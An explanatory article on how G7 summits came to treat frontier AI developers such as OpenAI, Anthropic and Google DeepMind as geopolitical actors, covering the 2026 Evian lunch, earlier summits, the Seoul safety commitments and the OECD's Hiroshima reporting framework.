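# The G7 and frontier AI companies: how leaders' summits came to deal with AI developers as geopolitical actors

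## What is the G7, and when does a company count as a geopolitical actor?

On 17 June 2026, at Evian-les-Bains in France, the leaders of the G7 held a working lunch with the heads of about a dozen technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Five days earlier, the United States government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two most advanced AI models, and the other governments at the lunch wanted to know on what terms they could keep using such systems. Some observers concluded that private firms had begun to deal with states as counterparts.

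### How the G7 works

The G7, or Group of Seven, is an informal group made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. Six of the countries first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, near Paris, to discuss the oil crisis and turmoil in currency markets. Canada joined in 1976 and the European Commission in 1977. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it over its annexation of Crimea. The seven countries account for about 45% of the world economy, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

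The G7 has no founding treaty or charter. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) describes it as a forum with no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members. The presidency passes to another country each January, and the country that holds it sets the agenda, hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings and supplies the staff and money. (President Emmanuel Macron thanked a "G7 Secretariat" at the end of the Evian summit, but he must have meant the host's own organising team.) France held the presidency in 2026, and the United States is next in the order of rotation given in *The G7*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A project that a host starts in June therefore has about six months before another government decides whether to keep it on the agenda.

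Each leader has a personal negotiator, called a sherpa after the guides who help climbers to a summit. In France, the president's diplomatic adviser does this job. The sherpas meet throughout the year to negotiate the texts the leaders will adopt. Ministers also work in "tracks", each with its own subject. The French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026* lists seven: finance, trade, foreign affairs, development, home affairs, the digital sector and the environment. France planned almost 60 working groups across these tracks.

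Frontier AI fits this structure badly. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on the digital ministers' meeting of October 2026, lists four existing G7 channels that deal with some part of AI security. The digital ministers have a working group, and national cybersecurity agencies have a group of their own. The finance track has a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, and the foreign ministers' track has the Ise-Shima Cyber Group. A model that can find flaws in banking software concerns all four, but no standing office above them coordinates their work.

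One way for people from outside the membership to attend a summit is by invitation from the presidency. For 2026, France invited the leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to Evian, along with the technology executives. The invitations don't entitle them to return in 2027, because the next host draws up its own list.

The other way in is through the engagement groups, of which France recognised 13. These coalitions prepare recommendations for the leaders. They work in parallel with the official negotiations to influence the result, according to Focus 2030's *G7 France 2026 focus on development issues*. They include the Civil 7 for civil society, the Labour 7 for trade unions and the Business 7 for employers.

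### What a summit text commits anyone to

The weight of a G7 text on AI depends on who agreed to it, and a leaders' statement is the strongest form because every leader has agreed to its wording. Sometimes the leaders put everything into one long communiqué, as they did in 2024 at Apulia in Italy, where it ran to 19,795 words. At Evian they adopted nine shorter texts totalling 9,161 words. The Council on Foreign Relations takes the absence of a joint communiqué, for the second year running, as a sign of deep divisions. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance*, judges the summit more favourably, counting 182 commitments in the nine texts against an average of 151 at earlier summits. The two readings are compatible, because separate texts let leaders agree on one subject at a time and leave out subjects on which they cannot agree.

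None of the leaders' nine texts was devoted to frontier AI. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's 2026 G7 Presidency* (2026) lists texts on subjects including cancer, Ebola, critical minerals, drug trafficking and the safety of children online. The leaders' agreements on frontier AI appear within texts on other subjects. According to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, they undertook to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Guests can support a text without having a vote on it, as all five guest leaders did with the one on children. The supporters Kirton lists for the nine texts are all countries, not companies.

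A host's press conference carries much less weight. In the transcript of his closing remarks, *G7*, Macron (2026) described a coming "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies on the risks of frontier models, with common standards and shared information on security, and said this was "exactly what we have agreed upon". No other leader had endorsed those words, though they may have accurately reflected the mood of the lunch. Kirton's inventory of the G7 bodies mentioned in the nine texts includes a platform for critical minerals but none for AI.

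The chair's statement lies between the two. It is a summary that the presidency issues on its own authority when the members have not all agreed on a text. The digital ministers' online meeting of 20 October 2026 produced one. According to 春夏冬, the French presidency, rather than the ministers together, "recognised" the risks of frontier models as global in nature. The members "were able to consider" several ways to coordinate better, including a dedicated high-level group, but nobody promised to set the group up.

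News reports can obscure this distinction. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported the next day that the G7 had "agreed to strengthen cooperation". Two weeks later, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that the United States had declined to join the other six members in a joint statement and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety*, citing Politico Europe, reported that a White House official called the French proposal vaguely defined and feared unnecessary bureaucracy.

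Even a text that all the G7 leaders have agreed on is not legally binding, and the usual complaint about the G7 is that it does not follow through. The leaders of the G20, a larger forum that works in much the same way, made a similar non-binding promise in 2014. They adopted a plan to raise their combined output by an extra 2.1% by 2018, but missed the target.

Non-binding commitments still have effects, mostly through the work they give officials. G7 summits led to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. In a smaller example after the Evian summit, the finance ministers approved joint exercises in October 2026 to rehearse authorities' responses to AI-driven cyberattacks on the financial system, according to The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks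 after IMF warning*. The leaders' instruction in June was not the only cause, since the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England had also been issuing warnings.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto tracks whether members keep their summit commitments. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, by the research group's director (Kirton, 2026), puts compliance with the G7's commitments on AI and quantum technology at 74%. For the digital commitments made in 2025 at Kananaskis, in Canada, compliance is 91% overall and 84% for the United States. These scores suggest that governments do not simply forget what they promised, but they are a weaker guide to whether the promises were worth much, since modest commitments are easy to keep. Kirton classed only seven of the fourteen Evian commitments on children's safety as ambitious.

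### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. General capability means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and look for weaknesses in a computer network. Governments worry about the last of these in particular. The October chair's statement lists cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control.

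Because the definition is relative, the companies at the frontier change with each release, and their number depends on where one draws the line. A strict count includes very few. Accounts of Evian repeatedly focus on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) calls the "big three". OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google, a Californian company. A looser count would also include other American developers, such as Meta and xAI, and Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek.

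The other G7 countries have smaller AI companies. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, lists those due at the lunch: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the United Kingdom. Several of them do not compete to build the most capable general-purpose models. Black Forest Labs, for example, makes image models, and Synthesia makes video.

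Two figures from late 2026 give a sense of the wider field, though neither is a census of frontier developers. By October, 31 organisations, seven of them Japanese, had published answers to the revised questionnaire on managing the risks of advanced AI that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs for the G7. Any developer of advanced systems may answer it. In November, seven companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments also signed; Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. So dozens of organisations develop advanced AI and take some part in its governance, but only a handful build the models that governments argue about, and most of that handful are subject to American law.

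### Four tests for a geopolitical actor

Behram (2026) observes in *The Company They Keep* that the G7 until recently treated the people who run AI companies as subjects of regulation, but courted them as guests at Evian. Others went further, with Axios' *New global order* (2026) calling the companies "the equivalent of nation-states" and the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, describing them as "quasi-diplomatic players". These labels are hard to dispute because it is unclear what evidence would count against them.

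A narrower definition helps. A geopolitical actor is a body whose own decisions change relations between states and with which states deal as a counterpart, not only as something to regulate. Four tests show how far a company fits it:

1. The company controls something that states need and cannot quickly replace.
2. Heads of government deal with it directly.
3. It signs international texts in its own name.
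4. It can refuse a state and bear the cost.

A company meets the test of control only if there is a real need for what it supplies, substitutes would be slow to arrive, and the company itself controls the supply. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told Chan that countries cut off from advanced models could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position", which concerns the need. The time it would take to switch suppliers is a separate question, and it differs between an office assistant and a tool that defends a power grid. If a government can order the supply shut off, the company controls it only for as long as that government allows.

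Direct dealing with national leaders is the easiest test for a company to pass and the weakest evidence that it is a geopolitical actor. Leaders meet executives all the time, and sitting next to one at a summit proves little. At Evian, Macron sat between Amodei and Marc Benioff, whose company, Salesforce, sells business software and is not known for frontier models. A meeting counts only if the leader and the company settle something that the leader could not have settled by instructing a regulator.

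Signing is more formal, as with the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) records the governments' side. Signing differs from answering the OECD questionnaire, in which a company reports on its conduct under a code that governments wrote. But it does not give a company the status of a state. Normally only states and international organisations can conclude treaties, and a company's signature on a political declaration creates no treaty obligation.

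The refusal test is the hardest to pass. A company has to keep refusing a government something it badly wants, and survive the loss of contracts, the loss of a market or legal penalties. Whether it can do so depends largely on which government it refuses. A company may be able to give up a small foreign market rather than comply, yet have no such choice with the government that controls its offices, staff and export licences.

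The tests therefore describe a company's relationship with a particular government rather than a fixed status. A company can be a counterpart to one government and an ordinary regulated business to another, and it can pass only some of the tests.

Ordinary lobbying by itself passes none of these tests. In June 2026 the Business 7 published *Business at Crossroads* (2026), a joint communiqué with chapters on trade, critical materials, finance, infrastructure, digital policy, energy and the workforce. Technology trade associations presented their own recommendations to the digital ministers, as TECHNATION's *2026 TECH7 Joint Declaration* (2026) records. In both cases businesses asked for decisions that remained with governments. Kirton contrasts this with the Evian lunch, where the executives attended a formal session of the summit on a single subject that, in his view, no leader knew well.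 The two categories can overlap, because a company that controls a scarce technology can also lobby, and governments will give its requests more attention because of that control.

A company does not become an actor just because states quarrel over it, either. Governments have long fought over oil fields and shipping lanes, which cannot make decisions. A company can be in a similar position when a state uses it as an instrument or a target. The order of 12 June 2026 changed relations between the United States and its allies within days, but it was the US government that chose to issue it. Anthropic chose to comply, and withdrew the two models from customers everywhere.

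## When had technology companies sat with heads of government before 2026?

Technology executives had met groups of national leaders several times before the Evian summit. At first they attended as guests and had no part in the summit texts. From 2018 companies also signed declarations alongside governments, and from 2023 they made their own commitments at a new series of summits on AI.

### Guests and witnesses

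The closest precedent for the Evian lunch was also in France, at the May 2011 summit in Deauville of the G8, as the G7 was called while Russia was a member. President Nicolas Sarkozy, the host, put the internet on the agenda and asked the industry to hold a forum first. Maurice Lévy, head of the advertising company Publicis, organised this "e-G8" in barely eight weeks with money from sponsors, and more than 1,500 people came to Paris for it. According to the e-G8 Forum (2011), Lévy then took five other executives to Deauville for an hour with the leaders: Eric Schmidt of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Hiroshi Mikitani of the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, the investor Yuri Milner and Stéphane Richard of France Telecom-Orange. Kirton counts this as the only formal session that G7 leaders held with private companies during a summit before 2026.

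The executives asked governments only to encourage investment, so that every citizen could have fast, safe and free access to the internet, and to help protect the physical networks. Lévy said the delegation was not bringing "a list of grievances or requirements". The executives had no common position on regulation. Fox Business' *Google, Facebook Warn on Internet Rules at E-G8* reports that Schmidt told the forum that governments should not legislate before they understood the consequences, and then argued about copyright with the head of Vivendi, whose music and games people often pirated.

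The leaders' text had something for both sides of that argument. In the G8's *Deauville Declaration* (2011), the leaders credited the internet's success to openness, transparency and freedom, and wrote that private investment needed a stable and predictable environment. They also renewed their commitment to act against copyright violations. The 19 paragraphs on the internet gave no task to Google, Facebook or any other named company. (The organisers claimed that the internet had never been on the leaders' agenda before, but the declaration itself refers to progress on access since the Okinawa summit, which took place in 2000.)

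The hour with the executives probably did not change the text. The Bangkok Post's *Internet bosses tell G8 to ensure world access to internet* reported that a draft already circulating that day contained the passages on openness and intellectual property. The companies may have influenced officials earlier. The G8 leaders wrote only that they had agreed on their principles "in the presence of some leaders of the Internet economy".

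Others thought the executives had too much access. EDRi's *G8 and e-G8 Summit on Internet freedom*, from a European network of digital rights groups, describes a rival press conference where the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and others complained that civil society had too few seats. Lévy expected the forum to become annual. But the presidency passed to the United States in 2012, and by Kirton's count the leaders held no other formal session with companies for 15 years.

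G7 leaders were discussing AI before they held a formal session with AI companies. The group had been drawing up principles for developers since 2023, through the Hiroshima Process, and Italy gave AI a full session at Apulia in 2024, as Behram notes. Pope Francis was the guest speaker. Kirton's count rules out a formal session with companies at Apulia or at Kananaskis in 2025, but not private meetings or side events. Behram claims only that Evian was the first G7 summit that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all attended, and that it was Altman's first G7 summit.

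Anthropic had already appeared before a body with far more formal power. In July 2023 the United Kingdom convened the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, where Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the members along with the UN Secretary-General and Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher. Clark told them that governments should not leave the development of AI to private companies alone. As a briefer he had no vote, and the members were represented by ministers and diplomats rather than heads of government.

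### Signing alongside states

In November 2018 companies began to sign the same texts as governments. That month Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at a UN forum on internet governance, as Digital Watch's *Macron launches Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* reports. This is a different document from the Paris Call on AI of November 2026. It has nine principles and is open to states, companies and associations. It launched with 370 signatories, including 51 governments and Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018). By early 2021 it had more than 1,100, including 79 states and 688 companies, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*.

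A company could sign the Call whether or not its government did. According to the Paris Peace Forum, Microsoft joined at the launch, but the United States had still not joined in early 2021 and did so only later. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei signed in 2019, although China did not. In that narrow sense the companies were acting independently of their home states, though they risked little by signing, since the principles are not law and the Call has no penalties.

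It is hard to establish what the Paris Call achieved. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, assessed the Call in partnership with Microsoft and praised it as the best available tool of its kind, but conceded that nobody monitors whether signatories follow the principles and that the Call has no way to press them to. China, Russia and India had not signed, which left out some of the states whose conduct mattered most. In March 2021, more than two years after the launch, France announced six working groups to turn the principles into practical tasks.

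The Christchurch Call of 2019, unlike the Paris Call, dealt with one kind of harm and contained specific commitments for governments and for online services. On 15 March that year a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and Macron brought political and technology leaders together in Paris. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies adopted the Call, a voluntary commitment to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*.

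It also led to some practical measures that September, when governments and companies meeting at the United Nations announced a protocol for coordinating their response after an attack, and a network of outside advisers. They also agreed to turn an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, into an independent organisation, as OpenGov Asia reported.

These measures did not prevent another livestreamed attack. Later in 2019 a far-right attacker streamed his assault on a German synagogue on Twitch, Amazon's video service. The recording stayed up for about half an hour, and users alerted the company to it, according to The Conversation's *Christchurch's legacy of fighting violent extremism online must go further*. One case can't show whether removal had become faster overall. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Response to the Christchurch Call* had judged the text "largely vague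 and symbolic" but thought it might still be worthwhile because it prompted companies to work together more. The protocol and the reformed industry forum support the second half of that judgement. By 2024 the Call had more than 130 members, including governments, companies and civil society groups, according to Howell (2024), *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*.

### Bletchley Park and early access to models

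In addition to a signature from frontier AI developers, governments wanted to test models before their public release, which only the developers could allow.

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and 27 other countries signed the summit's general declaration, but China did not take part in a smaller session on the second day. Every G7 member, Australia, Singapore and South Korea attended that session, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced afterwards that leading labs and governments would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", according to a later newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

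The written outcome was weaker than the announcement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement that nobody signed. The participants recognised the importance of working together on tests, and the statement calls for testing before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries". No company committed to giving a specific model to a specific institute by a set date. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) at the summit, but most of the models it needed to examine were American, and the statement gave it no clear right to examine them.

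Access then varied by company and model. The chair of the AI Security Institute wrote in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the institute had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the companies. But Politico reported that year, in a story relayed by the Center for AI Safety, that only Google DeepMind had given the institute early access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Computer Weekly reported that a concerned parliamentary committee had asked the government which models the institute had tested and whether the developers had changed anything as a result.

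Google DeepMind's record ended with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports TIME's finding that the company had not given the institute access to the model before releasing it in March 2025. A spokesperson said Google DeepMind had shared the model with the institute, presumably after the release.

The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had similarly released its Mythos 5.1 model to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations had received access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the story without having verified it. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, which is hard to reconcile with TIME's account of Gemini. Anthropic had not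 publicly explained its decision. It had let the institute examine an earlier Mythos model in April. The British government did not criticise the company, and a spokesperson pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

In each of these cases, a company withheld something a government wanted and faced no penalty, because the arrangement included none. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. The cases are weak evidence of corporate power under the refusal test. Companies risked little by refusing Britain, so the cases don't show what a company could withstand from a government prepared to punish it.

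### The Seoul commitments and the record of keeping them

Companies promised more at the next summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government did not join the declaration that states adopted at the same summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

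Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies without a safety framework covering these points were to publish one before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The companies chose the thresholds themselves, though they could consult their home governments.

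By the deadline, six of the original sixteen companies had fully complied, four had complied in part and six had fallen short. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, takes these figures from a tracker run by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group. The Midas Project (2025) named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully kept the promise, and a company could fail on this measure even if it had published a document.

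Simply counting published frameworks gives a somewhat better result. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, at one point showed frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories, including a draft from xAI. METR later added Nvidia, which left eight without one. Three of the eight were the Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that none of them had published a framework. Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had not published one either. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counted neither.

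Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so at most nine of the twelve companies wrote one because of it. The commitments may also have affected later revisions. At the time of the Paris summit, OpenAI said it was updating its framework in keeping with its Seoul commitments.

It is harder to judge whether the companies keep to their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and gave low scores. The paper acknowledges that this may be natural for a young field, since its standards come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. More seriously, it found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company will do or check afterwards whether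 it kept its word.

By July 2026 the five largest American developers had published fuller versions of their frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that they had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, rated Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but urged the company to reverse changes made in the third version, which took effect in February 2026. That version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had resembled the strongest promise made at Seoul, and Anthropic could withdraw it without asking any of the governments that had welcomed the commitments.

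### Paris and New Delhi

Companies faced fewer demands on safety at the next two summits. Officials, companies and researchers from more than 100 countries took part in the Paris summit in February 2025. Its statement deals mainly with serving the public interest, narrowing digital divides and supporting the UN's development goals (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The British government, which had started the series 15 months earlier, said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation.

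India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Altman and Amodei appeared on stage with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and AI companies made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated information on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both could be useful, particularly to countries where English is not the main language, but neither required a developer to hold back a dangerous model. The summit's name had also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

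### What was new by June 2026

Kirton describes Evian as the second meeting of its kind, which is accurate only for the G7's own summits. All the G7 members had already met OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Bletchley, though some did not send their top leader, and the United States sent its vice-president. At Evian, the G7 leaders met the heads of all three labs at their own summit, in a session devoted to AI. The basis for choosing guests had also changed since Deauville, where the delegation spoke for a forum of 1,500 people who disagreed with one another. In 2026, the French presidency invited individual companies because of what they could build.

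Two French presidents had done much to establish the practice of seating technology companies beside heads of government. Sarkozy had brought the internet executives to Deauville, and Macron had launched the Paris Call, led the Christchurch Call with Ardern and hosted the 2025 AI summit. In 2026 Macron was hosting the G7 for the last time.

The leaders' worries about access had changed the most. At Deauville they condemned arbitrary restrictions on the internet, and Schmidt criticised Iran and Syria for cutting their own citizens off during protests. In June 2026 the other leaders were concerned about a US restriction that applied to their citizens.

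## What had the G7 asked AI companies to do, and did they do it?

Before the Evian summit, the G7 had asked AI developers to follow a voluntary code of conduct and, from 2025, to answer a public questionnaire about how they did so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft answered it, while Meta and xAI did not. Nobody checks whether the companies that answered do what they described.

### The Hiroshima code

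The G7 countries were already cooperating on AI through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France proposed in 2018 and the OECD now hosts. Its member governments use it to work with experts on research and joint projects, but it did not give companies a code to follow.

The Hiroshima Process began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, when the leaders told their ministers to start discussions that year on generative AI, which produces text, images or software, and to cooperate with the OECD and GPAI. The leaders suggested governance, copyright, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use as subjects, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations considering joining the process's reporting framework. They did not list cyberattacks or weapons, two risks that worried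 the ministers three years later.

The G7's digital ministers adopted the results of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in December 2023, and the leaders then endorsed them (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The results include a set of guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct that lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI.

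The G7 asked that, before releasing a system, developers identify and reduce its risks, protect it against hackers and disloyal staff, and take care with any personal data and other people's intellectual property they feed into it. It also asked them to publish what the system can and can't do and which uses are unsuitable, and, where the technology allows, to give users a way to recognise AI-generated content, such as a watermark. After release, developers were to look for and deal with vulnerabilities and misuse, and work towards reporting incidents and sharing information with other developers, governments and researchers.

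The other four actions apply at any time. The developer should publish its risk management policy, prioritize safety research, help write and adopt technical standards, and direct its work towards problems such as climate change, health and education. None of the eleven actions sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop, but the Seoul commitments of 2024 called for companies to set their own.

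Like other G7 texts, the code is not legally binding. The members could have promised to write it into their own laws, but they disagreed about whether to regulate AI by law at all. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, while Japan relied on guidelines for business. A voluntary code could exist alongside both approaches, but a developer could ignore it without penalty from the G7.

### The questionnaire and who checks it

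In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the digital ministers committed to finding a way to monitor how developers applied the code, and they gave the job to the OECD. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. It launched the final version on 7 February 2025.

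The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The first two sections cover identifying and managing risks, including information security. The next two cover what the organisation publishes about its systems, how it governs itself and how it handles incidents. The last three cover the labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society. Almost all the questions require a written answer, which can be any length.

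Some of the questions cover matters of great interest to outsiders, such as how the organisation protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. But the organisation is never asked for a test result or for an example of a release it delayed because of one. At the end, the organisation ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate and truthful.

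The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD repeats this disclaimer beside the published reports and adds that being listed does not certify that an organisation complies with the code.

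There is a penalty on paper. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants if its report is more than a year old, if it ignores a request for more information, or if someone finds that it gave inaccurate answers or acted against them. The rules do not say who would look for such cases. The one-year limit is easier to apply, but in November 2026 the OECD's website still carried reports from the Japanese company SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 that dated from the spring of 2025. (The site may keep old reports as an archive after a company has lost its place among the participants.)

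### Which companies answered

The OECD published the first 19 reports by the end of April 2025, and the total under the first version had reached 25 by the end of that year. It launched version 2.0 in May 2026 and published 31 reports under it on 2 October and four more in November. The usual comparison of 19 organisations with 31 slightly exaggerates the growth, because the 19 covers only the opening weeks.

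Much of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Nine of the 31 reports came from French organisations, compared with none of the first 25. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. These organisations may have useful things to say about how they use AI, but they do not build frontier models. The OECD (2026) said it had revised the framework to reach beyond large model developers, so a rising number of reports is a poor measure of how much the public knows about the frontier companies.

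Their participation is as follows, up to the end of November 2026:

| Company | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Report | Report |
| Anthropic | Report | Report |
| Microsoft | Report | Report |
| Google (including Google DeepMind) | Report | Probably a report |
| Amazon | Report | Pledged, no report |
| Cohere | No report | Report |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, no report |
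| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |

There is doubt about Google because the OECD lists one American report of 2 October without a name. Google's 2025 report is also listed without a name, so the newer one is probably Google's too. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek could not have taken part. Participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions.

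When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had promised a report, including Mistral and Amazon. By the end of November, about 20 of them had published one. Anthropic also reported, although it was not on the list of pledges. At least nine of the 25 organisations in the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported in the second. They may still do so, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. It had asked for them by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis.

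Bogen and colleagues found that even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the questionnaire, fewer than half had submitted a report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could take good reports into account when buying AI systems or awarding funding. Without such an incentive, Meta and xAI had little reason to change their minds.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) was one of the shortest submitted in the first round. It ran to 10 pages, compared with 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft, according to the appendix to the study by Bogen and colleagues. It is short because more than 30 of its 39 answers only refer the reader to another page, usually on the company's own "Transparency Hub".

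The third question, for example, is how the organisation tests whether a model is fit to leave development. Anthropic answers by naming the section of its hub on internal and external risk assessments. The question about protecting model weights has five parts, covering cybersecurity, trade secrets, vulnerabilities, the frequency of reviews and insider threats. Anthropic answers all five in one sentence, naming two sections of the hub.

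Anthropic gives information directly in a few of its answers. It says that all staff learn about its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, when they join, and that it publishes a report on each model it releases, or an addendum to an earlier report. It also says it has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Another answer describes how it reminds users that they are talking to an AI system.

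OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on the same day, gives much more detail in the answers themselves. OpenAI writes that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its launch. The company names the British and American AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo, as testing partners. It also says that under its framework, a model that reaches "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further.

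Anthropic's approach has a practical advantage, since a company that answers to several governments and voluntary schemes can update one detailed page instead of rewriting the same material for each. But the page then changes after the company has submitted its report. Most of Anthropic's answers refer to the *Voluntary commitments* part of its hub, which now discusses the company's compliance with SB 53, a Californian law passed months after the April 2025 report. Readers who follow the links to learn what Anthropic did in April 2025 will therefore find a later account.

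### How good the answers are

The fullest study of the reports is by Bogen and colleagues at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research and policy organisations. They read 24 first-round reports, collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. They support the framework and regard it as an advance in international governance, but they found most answers general and hard to verify, including the more detailed ones.

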